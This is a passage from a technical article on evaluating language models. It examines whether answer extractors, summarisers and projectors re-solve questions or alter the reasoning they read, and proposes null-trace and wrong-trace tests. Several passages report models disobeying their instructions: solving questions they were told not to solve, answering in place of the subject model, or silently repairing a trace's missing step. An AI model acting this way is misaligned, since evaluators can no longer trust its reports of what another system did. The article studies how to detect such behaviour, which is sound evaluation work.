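Ning and colleagues then reversed the roles, having the weaker model review the stronger one's drafts, and the drafts mattered much more. On HLE, GPT-4o-mini scored 10.0% with a null draft and 22.0% with Gemini Flash's draft, a content effect of 12.0 points. For the same pair on LiveCodeBench, the content effect was 25.1 points. The content effect was positive and significant in every reversed run except pair 1 on HLE, where the drafts were right only 18.0% of the time.

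So the content effects in the original direction were small because a weak draft gives a strong reviewer little it doesn't already have, not because models can't use a draft. The reversed runs also show the risk of using a weak reviewer. GPT-4o-mini could have matched the 41.7% accuracy of Gemini Flash's drafts on HLE by copying them, but it lost almost half of that accuracy by revising them.

### Why these figures are not an extractor's error rate

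Ning and colleagues prompted the model to find errors in the draft and then give its own best answer, so it was supposed to replace wrong answers. An extractor gets nearly the opposite instructions. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), which describes a synthetic science corpus for training language models, uses an extraction prompt that includes the line "DO NOT solve the question yourself", forbids generating a new answer, and lets the extractor return NO_ANSWER. The 110 corrected answers on GPQA show what a strong model can do when asked to improve a wrong response, but they provide almost no evidence of how often an extractor corrects one against instructions.

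A model may also solve the task again even when told not to. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed reasoning models a question and a piece of reasoning, and asked only whether the reasoning was helpful. They told the models not to solve the question, but in early trials the models tended to solve it anyway, so the researchers had to write the first words of each model's reasoning to keep it on task. Some of those judgements arguably require a solution, since it is hard to tell whether an argument is correct without working through it. A model that only has to copy out a stated answer has less need to solve the question.

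A model can also rely too heavily on the text it is given. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) compared the answers models gave when they saw no message from another model, its original message, or a message that reached the opposite conclusion. Incorrect messages changed up to 32% of answers that would otherwise have been correct, and in 94% of the audited harmful cases, the model had copied the specific wrong answer. In *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026), Qwen3-4B copied more when it saw another model's full reasoning than when it saw only the answer. On medical exam questions, matching answers rose from 45 to 93 where the other model was right and from 23 to 67 where it was wrong. An extractor should copy a wrong answer, although doing so is a failure in a system meant to solve problems.

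### Strong models that continue weak reasoning

Experiments in which one model continues another's reasoning give an idea of how well a strong grader could finish a truncated response. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) cut models' reasoning off about 30% of the way through, altered it, and let either the same model or another one continue. Some alterations were harmless and others introduced errors or irrelevant text. The researchers counted a problem as solved if at least five of eight continuations were correct.

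When a 1.5-billion-parameter model continued its own altered reasoning, it solved 65.3% of the problems. QwQ-32B solved 97.1% when it continued the small model's reasoning, close to the 99.3% it solved when it continued its own. The small model solved only 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's reasoning, so the result depended almost entirely on which model finished the work. However, the researchers used only problems that every model could already solve, so the experiment doesn't show how often a strong model succeeds when it continues a weak model's reasoning on a problem the weak model can't solve. The models could also reason for as long as they needed.

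Weak reasoning has more influence when the model reading it cannot reason first. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) took one model's reasoning, had another model remove any stated answers, and gave the rest to several readers that had to answer immediately. The task was to calculate clinical values from patient notes. The table shows the readers' accuracy on 100 questions with no reasoning and with reasoning from Nemotron-1.5B, the smallest model.

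| Model giving the answer | No reasoning | Nemotron-1.5B's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | 10% | 14% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 18% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45% | 24% |
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 30% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 38% | 34% |

The stronger readers all did worse with Nemotron's reasoning than with none, so at least some of the time they were following it instead of solving the task again. But every row in the right-hand column uses the same reasoning, so if the readers had contributed nothing, they should have scored about the same. Their accuracy ranged from 14% to 34%. Part of that spread could be leakage, and part could be better reading, since a stronger model may make more sense of confused working, and each reader had to complete the final step itself once the stated answers were removed.

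### An earlier control from research on explanations

Researchers who study models' explanations met a similar problem before language models were common graders. They wanted to know whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answer, but the observer might succeed without the explanation because the question is easy, or succeed because the explanation states the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure that accounts for both. It uses "leakage" to mean that an explanation gives away the answer of the model that wrote it. Graders are supposed to read that answer, so this is different from a grader supplying the answer.

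Their observer is a language model that makes three predictions for each item: from the question and explanation together, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone. Write *a* = 1 if the first prediction matches the model's answer and 0 if it doesn't, and define *b* in the same way for the question alone. The explanation's effect on that item is *a* − *b*, which is 1 if it helped, −1 if it misled and 0 if it made no difference. The third prediction sorts the items into two groups. If the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone, the item counts as leaking. The final measure is the average effect in each group, with equal weight on the two groups:

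LAS = ½ (mean of *a* − *b* for non-leaking items + mean of *a* − *b* for leaking items).

The equal weights matter because most explanations give the answer away. By the observer's estimate, about 85% of human explanations did so on one dataset of commonsense questions and about 97% on a dataset of sentence pairs. On the sentence pairs, the observer predicted 93.7% of answers correctly with one method's explanations, but those explanations had an adjusted score of −15.8 points, compared with +4.3 for human explanations.

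A model observer is a rough substitute for a person. Hase and colleagues checked their automated observer by doing its task themselves on 600 items. Their judgements of which explanations leaked had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the model's, and the item-level effects correlated at only 0.29.

An extractor, like the observer in this method, should be judged against the answer the model actually gave, whether or not that answer is right. Grading should also keep the method's separation between responses that state an answer and those that only imply one, because a grader has the most room to contribute when the answer is only implied. The method's equal weighting doesn't suit a benchmark score, where every response counts once. A problem confined to the 3% of responses without a stated answer can move that score by at most three percentage points.

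### The matching experiment for a grading step

Evaluators can measure how often an extractor solves the task again by keeping its prompt and settings fixed and changing only the trace it reads. Angela's problem, which has a reference answer of 38, illustrates the four kinds of trace.

| Trace | Example | Faithful output | Sign of re-solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | The subject model's own response | The answer it states, if any | 38, when readers can't find 38 in the text |
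| Null | "I will work through this step by step. That gives the final answer." | NONE | 38 |
| Wrong | "3 × 14 = 42, and 42 − 4 = 36." | 36 | 38 |
| Mismatched | A full solution to another problem, ending in 15 | 15 or NONE, depending on the instructions | 38 |

The null trace shouldn't contain an answer, because an extractor that copied the answer would be working correctly. Ning and colleagues' null draft ends with an answer letter, so it works for a reviewer but not for an extractor. Yang and colleagues' "uninformative" reasoning is a better template. They wrote 15 filler passages that sound like someone working towards a conclusion but contain no facts about any problem.

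Wrong traces should contain the subject model's own mistakes where possible, because a grader may correct an invented slip more easily than a real misunderstanding. Mismatched traces need an answer different from the reference, or you can't tell whether the grader copied the answer or solved the task again. Yang and colleagues also used reasoning that correctly solves a slightly altered version of the question. If the altered question says five years instead of four, the trace correctly reaches 37. An extractor that returns 38, the answer to the original question, can't have been fixing faulty arithmetic, because the trace's arithmetic is correct.

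Evaluators also need to run the grader alone on the same questions. If it can't solve a problem, its failure to return the reference answer isn't evidence that it refrained from trying. They should also run each input more than once, since answers can change even when the trace stays the same. In Ning and colleagues' data, GPT-5-mini scored 61.1% on the programming problems in one run and 59.5% in another with the same prompt.

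Suppose an extractor reads 200 wrong traces from four-option questions. It returns the reference answer 12 times and the two remaining wrong options 8 times in total. Random misreading would account for about 4 answers per option, leaving 8 of the 12 reference answers as likely corrections, or 4% of the wrong traces. For a subject model whose true accuracy is 60%, that would add 0.4 × 4% = 1.6 percentage points to the score.

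The combination of results matters more than any one of them:

- **NONE on null traces and 36 on wrong ones.** The extractor is reading the text. If it scores a model higher than a fixed rule does, it has probably recovered answers that the rule missed.
- **38 on null traces but 36 on wrong ones.** The extractor solves the problem only when it finds no answer. The damage is limited to unfinished or empty responses, and evaluators can estimate it from how common those are.
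- **NONE on null traces but 38 on wrong ones.** The extractor corrects mistakes. Evaluators who tested it only with null traces, as some researchers have tested judges, would miss this entirely.
- **38 on both.** The extractor is solving the problems itself, and the score says more about the extractor than about the subject model. If mismatched traces also produce 38, the text has little influence on the output.

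Unfinished responses are worth testing separately because they fall between a null trace and a complete one. Evaluators can adapt von Recum and colleagues' method by cutting real responses at several points and passing each fragment to the extractor, which should return NONE if the fragment ends before the answer appears. They can also let the subject model continue from the same points to see how many of those problems it would have solved with more space. This helps them distinguish problems it missed because the length limit was unfairly short from problems it could not have solved.

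The experiment also works for summarisers, if someone checks whether the summary keeps the weaker model's wrong step. It works less well for judges, because a correct verdict doesn't show how the judge reached it. A judge that reads "36" and correctly replies "incorrect" may have compared 36 with a reference answer or solved the problem itself.

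## Extracting and summarising answers with another model

Evaluators can prevent the extractor from solving the problem itself by using fixed rules instead of a language model, but they then lose every answer the rules miss.

### How many answers fixed rules miss

Yan and colleagues counted how often different ways of running GPQA Diamond failed to produce a readable answer. The table shows four of their six subject models. "Harness" is the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which recorded "[invalid]" for Gemma on Angela's problem.

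| Subject model | Harness | Harness with extra format instructions | Custom prompts | Phi-4 as projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 89.4% | 100% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 45.0% | 19.2% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3% | 16.2% | 29.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0% |

On the larger GPQA Main set, Phi-4's failure rate under the harness was 91.3%. The main cause was that the harness did not apply a chat template, the set of markers that show a model where the user's message ends and its own reply begins. Without those markers, Phi-4 tended to write nothing, and no extractor can recover an answer from an empty response. With the custom prompts, which used the right template and clearer format instructions, an ordinary text pattern could read almost every answer.

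Gemma also improved mainly because of the prompts. Its accuracy was about 15% with the harness, 30.3% with the custom prompts and 31.8% with the projector, so the second model added only 1.5 percentage points. The projector helped Llama much more, raising its accuracy from 20.7% to 32.8%. Almost 30% of Llama's responses had been unreadable even with the custom prompts, possibly because they were too long.

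The zeros in the last column partly result from the projector's instructions, which require it to pick an option whatever the response contains. Suppose 30% of responses reach no conclusion and the projector guesses among four options. The failure rate would still be zero, but the guesses would add about 7.5 points to the score.

*REST* (2025), which tests models on several problems at once, compared rules with a model extractor more directly by scoring answers both with text patterns and with Gemma-3-27B. The extraction prompt told Gemma not to answer the questions itself, even those the subject model had skipped. Across five mathematics benchmarks, switching to Gemma raised one subject model's accuracy by an average of 2.9 points and that of a higher-scoring model by 1.3. The weaker model may have gained more because it wrote messier answers that Gemma could still extract. But weaker models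 would also gain more if Gemma solved the problems itself, so the results fit both explanations. The researchers kept the text patterns as their default.

The same uncertainty affects a larger result in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), which studies ways to improve a model's prompt automatically. One method appeared to raise Gemma 4's accuracy by 6.1 points, from 67.7% to 73.8%. The researchers then had Qwen3.8-27B extract answers from the responses marked wrong. This raised the starting score to 91.1% and shrank the gain to 1.5 points, which they took as evidence that the method had mainly improved formatting. That is probably right, but an extractor that substituted its own answers would also shrink the gain, because it would pull both scores towards its own accuracy. The extraction prompt allowed an empty answer but did not forbid solving the question. Running the extractor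 on null traces would help distinguish the two explanations.

Extractors sometimes answer the question themselves instead of extracting the subject model's answer. *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, used as the extractor, occasionally did this when the subject model had given no clear response. The researchers therefore hid the question from GPT-4o.

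### Rules that abstain

A rule-based extractor can avoid guessing by accepting only answers that the response explicitly states. The one in *Same Answer, New Box*, from October 2026, looks for an option letter in an answer box (a formatting command that many models use for their final answer), after "the answer is" or "Answer:", alone on a line, or after "option" or "choice". It checks for these forms in a fixed order and takes the last answer in the first form it finds. If it finds none, it gives no answer and the response counts as wrong.

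Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good outputs. Models rewarded for correct mathematics answers often seem to improve on other subjects too. To see how much of this improvement was real, the study took responses from models before and after such training and scored them twice, once with extractors copied from public evaluation code and once with the abstaining extractor.

On one question about average speed, the untrained model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s," and the trained model put the letter B in an answer box. Both were right, but an extractor that reads only boxes marked only the trained model correct. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, training appeared to raise accuracy by 30.6 points with that extractor, but by 9.8 points when the abstaining extractor was used on the same responses.

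Across three multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with the abstaining extractor. So 82% of the reported gain came from models changing where they wrote their answers. This figure comes from four pairs of models with about seven billion parameters, all from one group of releases. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained differently, format explained only 2.1% of the gain, with a confidence interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The untrained 32-billion-parameter model already put nearly every answer in a box when asked, so training could do little to improve its formatting.

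Abstaining can also distort a comparison if the extractor's rules cover one model's phrasing better than another's. In the ARC-Challenge example, the abstaining extractor found no answer in 56 of the untrained model's 500 responses, but in only 7 of the trained model's. A different extractor, which also reads letters elsewhere in the text, found the correct answer in 43 of those 56. It measured a gain from training of 1.0 point, so the 9.8-point figure is too high.

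Looser extraction rules allow guessing again. In a pilot, a more permissive extractor returned unstated answers for 10.0% of the untrained model's responses and 4.2% of the trained model's. Because these rates differ, the guesses can change the apparent benefit of training as well as the individual scores.

To check the abstaining extractor, the study had two Claude models read a sample of 2,720 responses, with a third settling disagreements. They were instructed to report the option each response committed to, or NONE, and not to solve the question. When the extractor read a letter, the Claude models read the same one 98.6% of the time. In about a tenth of all responses, they found an answer where the extractor had found none. When the responses were scored by the Claude models' readings, 77% of the reported gain was due to format, but the sample was too small to tell whether this really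 differs from 82%.

The extra answers are some evidence that the Claude models were reading answers rather than solving the problems themselves. By the published counts, about 59% of the extra answers from untrained models and 69% of those from trained models were correct, compared with about 64% for both groups when the extractor could read the answer. Models as capable as the Claude models would probably have been right more often if they had been solving the problems. However, no person has checked the Claude models' readings.

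Rule-based extractors differ most in what they do when no pattern matches. *SLMJury* (2026) looks for hash signs, answer boxes and set phrases, then falls back to the last number in the response, whether or not it was meant as an answer. *SEPAL* (2026) returns an invalid result instead. It also tests the extractor on text that should not match, such as an ordinary "yes" or "no" in the middle of an explanation. When one rule turned out to be too narrow, *SEPAL* corrected it for every method and rescored all the affected saved responses. Each results file records which version of the extractor produced it.

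An extractor that often abstains limits what any later stage can achieve. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) extracts scientific claims and then checks them. For claims about crystal symmetry, its extractor produced something checkable in only 54% of cases, so even a perfect checker would have missed any errors in the other 46%. Similarly, a benchmark score cannot exceed the share of responses from which the extractor reads an answer. Evaluators should report that share separately for each subject model, because a gap between models' scores may reflect differences in how often the extractor finds an answer.

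### Small models as extractors

A small language model can handle more varied wording than fixed rules can, and it is less able than a stronger model to leak its own knowledge into the results. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, used Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to extract answers from the outputs of reasoning models. They were studying how often a model reaches the right answer and then reasons its way to a wrong one. They cut each reasoning trace after every step, made the model being studied answer immediately, and recorded the earliest point at which the answer was correct.

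Leakage would be especially damaging in this experiment, because one answer supplied by the extractor is enough to make it look as if the subject model had solved the problem early. If the extractor supplied the right answer for 1% of fragments, independently, a trace with 20 fragments and no correct answer would have an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of appearing to contain one. Caldarella and colleagues gave their extractor only the trace, without the question. Most of their benchmarks also depend on images, which the extractor never saw, so it had little chance to solve the problems itself.

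In principle, extracting an answer should need much less ability than the task itself. Copying 38 from "So Angela is 38" takes no arithmetic. *xFinder* (2024), a family of models trained to extract answers, supports this. On its developers' own test set, the half-billion-parameter version extracted 96.9% of answers correctly, and the eight-billion-parameter version 96.6%. Matching reasoning to an option also seems easier than answering. In Yan and colleagues' standard test, Llama-3.1-8B answered 20.7% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly, but it picked the right option for 92.9% when they gave it experts' explanations.

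But expert explanations are clear and correct. A small model may still misread a weak model's response that changes direction several times or buries its answer in notation. *CompassVerifier* (2025), a family of models trained to check responses against reference answers, suggests that the effect of size depends on the kind of answer. These models' task is harder than extraction because they must both find the answer and judge whether it is equivalent to the reference.

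| Type of answer | 3 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 95.7 | 96.2 |
| Short text | 78.8 | 88.4 |
| Formula | 68.8 | 79.9 |
| Several parts | 80.8 | 93.6 |

The larger model has almost no advantage on multiple-choice questions, but scores about 10 to 13 points higher on the other types shown. A small extractor therefore makes sense for option letters and plain numbers. For formulas and answers with several parts, an evaluator may need a larger extractor and stronger safeguards against it re-solving the question.

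Published error rates do not reliably predict how a specialised grader will perform on a new benchmark. In its developers' tests, the seven-billion-parameter version of *xVerify* was 96.4% accurate, and even the half-billion version beat a 32-billion-parameter general judge. In *CompassVerifier*'s comparison, however, an eight-billion-parameter *xVerify* model averaged 74.7, while the largest *CompassVerifier* model averaged 89.2. Each team's models did well on that team's own test, so an evaluator still needs to check a grader on responses from the benchmark being used.

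Evaluators can also combine rules with a small model. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) applies text patterns first and uses Qwen2.5-7B only if they fail. The model then doesn't process answers that are already clear, but it does receive every response that contains no answer. The prompt therefore needs to let the model abstain, and the model's readings should be easy to check. The extraction prompt in *QVAC Genesis III* asks for a brief explanation of what in the response indicated the answer. The Claude models in *Same Answer, New Box* had to quote the shortest phrase that showed the answer. A program can search the response for that phrase and reject the extracted answer if the phrase is missing.

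### How a summary can improve the reasoning

Quoting works less well for summaries, because a summariser has to choose which steps to keep and put them in its own words. The examples below are invented responses to Angela's problem. All of them end in the correct answer, so the changes would matter only if the evaluation graded the reasoning.

| Subject model's text | Summary | Change |
|---|---|---|
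| "3 × 14 = 42. Do I subtract 4 or add it? I'll guess 38." | "Subtracted 4 from 42 to get 38." | Removes the doubt |
| "3 × 14 = 52, and 52 − 4 = 48. No, it's 38." | "Tripled 14 and subtracted 4 to get 38." | Removes the arithmetic error |
| "Brett is 14. 3 × 14 = 42. Angela is 38." | "Angela will be 42 in four years, so she is 38 now." | Supplies the missing connection |

Each summary is fluent and mathematically correct, and a grader given only the summaries would give all three responses full marks. The problem with the third summary is especially easy to miss because every number in it appears in the response or the question.

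Yan and colleagues' published responses include a real example. Their projector restates the subject model's reasoning before choosing an option. On a quantum mechanics question, Qwen2.5-7B listed four operators and gave a general formula for combining them, but never substituted the operators into the formula. Phi-4, acting as the projector, listed the result of that substitution among the trace's "key conclusions". It then compared the options with the expanded formula and chose the closest, since none matched exactly. The substitution is routine, but the options were written in expanded form, so Qwen2.5-7B needed to do it to choose between them. Phi-4 did it instead, although its prompt included an instruction not to solve the question again.

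### Making gaps visible

A summariser is less likely to fill in missing information if its instructions give it a way to report that the information is missing. *RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026), a study of how models develop research ideas, provides a good template. In the experiment, a model is given the problem that a published paper addressed and tries to work out the paper's solution by asking up to 100 yes-or-no questions. After every ten questions, it summarises what it has worked out so far.

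The prompt requires the model to write "Not recovered from the transcript" for the mechanism, the experiments or the expected results if no Yes answer directly supports that field. A Yes supports only the exact point in the question. If a Yes confirms that the method retrieves documents, the model may say so, but it may not name a particular retrieval system. A No can rule an idea out, and an Unknown counts as no evidence either way.

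These instructions seem to work fairly well. In one version of the experiment, the researchers planted a plausible but wrong idea in the background material. When a model asked about the idea and learned it was wrong, the idea still appeared in the final summary in 2–7% of games. The model being tested writes these summaries itself, so the experiment does not show how a separate, stronger summariser would behave, but the rules would be easy to adapt for one. A faithful summary of the third response in the table might read: "Calculated 3 × 14 = 42. Stated that Angela is 38. Reason for going from 42 to 38: not given."

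Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) applied similar rules to the steps of an argument. They turned models' reasoning about logic puzzles into graphs that show which claims follow from which. A language model extracts the claims, and another pass discards any that the nearby text does not support. To find the basis for a claim, the model is given the reasoning trace only up to the last sentence supporting that claim, so it can't use a later justification. If the argument needs a premise that the trace never states, the system marks the gap with a placeholder. However, one stage does fill in missing details that the text directly implies.

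The researchers checked 200 of the extracted inferences by hand and found 75.5% fully correct. Most of the others lacked a premise, and few were made up. Gao and colleagues had a language model condense research papers into a problem and a solution. Human reviewers judged 93% of 100 condensed papers correct, and the faulty ones again mostly left something out, here a distinctive part of the method.

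Neither result shows that summarisers preserve mistakes. Published papers contain few of the false starts found in a weak model's reasoning, so the summarisers had little to correct. A summariser can also help the subject model by leaving out a wrong step.

### Six extractors on the same reasoning

Changing the extractor can show which findings depend on it. Berdoz and colleagues had six language models extract claims from the same traces by Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 235B. They calculated each trace's "efficiency", which measures how much its reasoning concentrates on a few claims instead of spreading over many side branches.

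| Extractor | Kimi's traces | DeepSeek's traces | Qwen3's traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Kimi | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

DeepSeek's traces had the lowest efficiency with all six extractors, but with two of them, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS, the margin was only 0.01, much less than the variation between runs. Whether Kimi's or Qwen3's traces were the most efficient depended on the extractor.

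The efficiency values themselves varied considerably between extractors. The figure for Qwen3's traces ranged from 0.15 to 0.29, and GPT-OSS rated DeepSeek's traces about twice as efficient as Qwen3 did, although Berdoz and colleagues report a variation of only 1.9% across extractors. They also conclude that no extractor systematically favoured its own family. DeepSeek's low value for its own traces supports this, but Qwen3 gave its own traces the highest value in the table. With three runs per extractor, that could be chance, but it is a good reason not to use an extractor from the same family as a subject model.

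Even the same extractor did not always find the same claims when it was run again. The researchers measured the overlap between repeated runs as the number of claims found in both, divided by the number found in either. The highest overlap was 0.98, for GPT-5.2 on Qwen3's traces and for both GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek on DeepSeek's traces. The lowest was 0.65, for GPT-OSS on DeepSeek's traces. A large difference between subject models may remain when the extractor changes, but evaluators should not compare efficiency values from different extractors.

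### Grading from a summary or from the full text

Few studies have directly compared grades based on summaries with grades based on the full text. The closest test is *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), which covers AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. Mohammadi simulated a customer support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs, so the right verdict on each run was known. A 14-billion-parameter judge model then looked for faults, either by reading only the customer's request and the agent's final reply or by checking each step.

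Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. When the judge saw only the request and the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the correct versions of those runs just as often because the text it read was identical, so it could not tell them apart. When Mohammadi told the same judge to check each step, it flagged every fault of these four types and none of 100 correct runs. The 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate goes up to 3.6%.

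A final reply differs from a summary because it isn't written to describe the run, and a good summary might have mentioned the faulty step. The judge also received different instructions in the two conditions. Single faults in a scripted support desk are probably easier to find than mistakes in a long mathematical argument. But the experiment still shows that a grader can't detect an error that its input leaves out, and that a high detection rate can hide this problem unless evaluators also grade the correct versions.

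Evaluators who have the full responses can run a similar test on their own summariser. They can grade each response from the full text and from the summary, then check whether most of the marks that change are higher for the summary. It also helps to include responses with a known error, along with corrected versions. If the summaries of both versions receive the same mark, the summariser has probably removed the error.

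This is harder with closed models, whose developers usually withhold the full reasoning trace, as Berdoz and colleagues found when choosing models to study. If a developer provides only a summary of the reasoning, outside evaluators can't tell what it corrected or left out. They can still grade the final answer, but a grade for the reasoning would partly reflect the work of the person or model that wrote the summary.

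## Hiding or rewriting the question before grading

A grader that never sees the question has much less information for solving the problem itself. Yan and colleagues use this principle in a method they call cascaded information disclosure. They split each question in two, giving one part to the subject model and the other to the projector, which learns about the first part only from the subject model's response. Their main aim was to get fuller reasoning from the subject model, but the split also limits what the projector can add.

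### Splitting a multiple-choice question

A multiple-choice question goes through three steps:

1. The subject model receives the question without the options. Its prompt explains that another model will use its reasoning to choose an option, and forbids it to quote, paraphrase or repeat the question. It writes out its reasoning and then a final answer in its own words.
2. The projector receives this text and the options. Its prompt tells it not to solve the question and to pick the option closest to the trace's conclusion, even if the match is poor. In the first version of their paper, Yan and colleagues confirm that the projector has no access to the question.
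3. A program compares the chosen letter with the reference answer.

If the subject model repeats the question in its output, hiding it from the projector doesn't work. In a published example from ARC-Challenge, the question is "Which of these is not part of an atom?", and the options are isotope, proton, nucleus and electron. With the options, Phi-4 checked each one and correctly chose isotope. Without them, it began by writing that it had to determine which component is not part of an atom, so its first sentence revealed the question. It then wrote that the nucleus is part of an atom, but ended by listing it among the things that are not, along with molecules, ions, quarks and photons.

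Phi-4 was also the projector here, and it picked nucleus because that answer appeared in the trace. The answer was wrong, but it matched the trace. Phi-4 could have picked the correct answer, isotope, from its own knowledge, as it had in the ordinary test. It wrote that isotopes are not a fundamental part of an atom's structure, a point absent from the trace, but it passed over isotope because the word wasn't in the trace. A projector can therefore follow a wrong trace on a question it can answer correctly, although one example doesn't show how often that happens.

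The question also suits this method poorly, because many things are not part of an atom and the subject model isn't shown the options. "A molecule" would have been a correct answer, but the projector would have had no good option to pick.

### Rewriting Angela's problem

In maths problems, Yan and colleagues hide the numbers instead of the options, as in the rewritten version of Angela's problem that Gemma solved. They used 100 GSM8K problems that other researchers had turned into templates by hand. In Angela's problem, Brett's age becomes *age1*, the four years become *years*, and "three times" becomes *mult*.

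Gemma wrote the equation

*age2* + *years* = *mult* × *age1*,

where *age2* is Angela's age now, and rearranged it to *age2* = *mult* × *age1* − *years*. The projector that turned this formula into code received only Gemma's text.

The projector can interfere less here than in multiple choice. It isn't given the question or the numbers, and its output should be a formula, so it can't simply supply 38. But it could still repair the formula. If Gemma had set up the equation correctly but then written "+ *years*" in its answer, a capable model could tell from the equation that the sign was wrong and write code that subtracts. Evaluators can catch this by running the code and the subject model's stated formula on the same values and comparing the results.

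Rewriting a problem can also give the answer away to the subject model. The template for Angela's problem includes a rule that *age1* × *mult* − *years* must be greater than 0, which keeps Angela's age positive. The left-hand side is the formula that the subject model is supposed to find, and the rule appears in the published text of the question. Gemma wrote out its own steps and may not have used the rule, but another model could copy it. If other templates contain similar rules, the scores on rewritten problems will be too high whatever the projector does. Evaluators should remove such rules before the subject model sees the problem.

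### Scores with different projectors

Yan and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They passed each model's traces back to that model (self-projection), to Phi-4 and, on GPQA only, to GPT-4o. The table shows accuracy on GPQA Diamond.

| Subject model | Standard test | Self-projection | Phi-4 as projector | GPT-4o as projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.7% | 31.8% | 32.8% | 35.3% |
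| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3% | 31.3% | 31.8% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.3% | 30.3% | 34.8% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41.4% | 40.4% | 41.9% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 47.0% | 42.4% | 44.9% | 46.5% |
| Phi-4 | 58.1% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 47.5% |

On all four benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst subject models was smaller than in standard testing. The gaps below are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Standard test | Self-projection | Phi-4 as projector | GPT-4o as projector |
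|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 13.2 | 10.7 | 5.2 | not tested |
| GPQA Diamond | 37.4 | 21.2 | 19.7 | 12.1 |
| GPQA Main | 29.2 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 17.9 |
| GSM8K, 100 problems | 66 | 55 | 53 | not tested |

Yan and colleagues conclude that standard tests exaggerate the differences between models. They argue that weaker models reason better when the question comes in stages, and that these models no longer lose marks for badly formatted answers. They also report that stronger projectors produce smaller gaps, except on GPQA Main, where the gap was larger with GPT-4o than with either of the other projectors.

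The gap depends only on the best and worst models, so one unusual score can change it a lot. On GPQA Diamond, the unusual score is Llama's 20.7% in the standard test, where about 29% of its responses were unreadable. If those responses had been right as often as the readable ones, Llama would have scored about 29%, close to its 31.8% with self-projection. Without Llama, self-projection narrows the gap only from 27.8 to 21.2 points, entirely because Phi-4 does worse when it can't see the options. On this benchmark, formatting explains more of the narrowing than better reasoning does.

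The GSM8K results are even harder to interpret. Gemma's accuracy rose from 21% in the standard test to 74% with Phi-4 as projector, and Phi-4's rose from 52% to 91%. But the standard scores came from the Language Model Evaluation Harness, without the chat templates and custom prompts that had made most GPQA answers readable. With only 100 problems, each score also has a standard error of up to five percentage points.

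Self-projection had mixed effects on larger models' GPQA Diamond scores. DeepSeek V3.1 without extended reasoning fell from 72.7% to 67.7%, and GPT-4.1 fell from 68.7% to 62.1%. DeepSeek V3.1 with reasoning rose from 64.1% to 71.7%, moving from last place to first. The method was harder for only two of the three models, although Yan and colleagues describe it as the more challenging test for these models. The gap between the best and worst scores grew slightly, from 8.6 to 9.6 points.

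### Leakage as another explanation

A projector that supplied its own answers, as in the substitution model described earlier, would also narrow the gap between the scores, and so would even one that guessed at random.

Self-projection helps separate the explanations because it involves no stronger model. On GPQA Diamond, the gap was 25.3 points narrower with projection by GPT-4o than on the standard test, and self-projection alone narrowed it by 16.2 points. Leakage from a stronger projector could therefore explain at most the other 9.1 points. The 16.2 points may still include some guessing, because a model can also guess from the options when it reads its own trace.

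Most of those 9.1 points appeared when GPT-4o replaced Phi-4 as the projector. The three weakest subject models gained between 2.5 and 3.5 points, while Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-4 each lost 4.0. The average over all six barely changed, from 39.6% to 40.0%. Substitution would produce this pattern if GPT-4o's own choices were right about 40% of the time, more often than the weak models and less often than the strong ones.

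Chance could produce it too. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 35% has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Changing the projector from Phi-4 to GPT-4o shifted the gap by 15 answers, with eight fewer correct for Phi-4 and seven more for Gemma. On GPQA Main, which has 448 questions, the same change widened the gap. These results are too noisy to show either that GPT-4o measures the models better or that it leaks more.

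The projector had a larger effect on ARC-Challenge. Llama scored 80.4% when it read its own traces and 87.7% when Phi-4 read them. The traces were the same, so the whole 7.3-point difference comes from the second model. Much of it could come from Phi-4 reading more accurately. Given experts' explanations of GPQA Diamond questions, Phi-4 picked the right option 98.5% of the time and Llama 92.9%. If about 88% of Llama's ARC traces pointed to the right option, a similar difference in reading would add about five points. The other two points or so could come from leakage, chance or traces that are harder to read than an expert's explanation.

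Yan and colleagues did not run an experiment with null and wrong traces, which would give a clearer answer. Their test with expert explanations shows that projectors can follow correct reasoning, but a projector that solved the question itself would appear to do the same.

### Rules compared with a language-model projector

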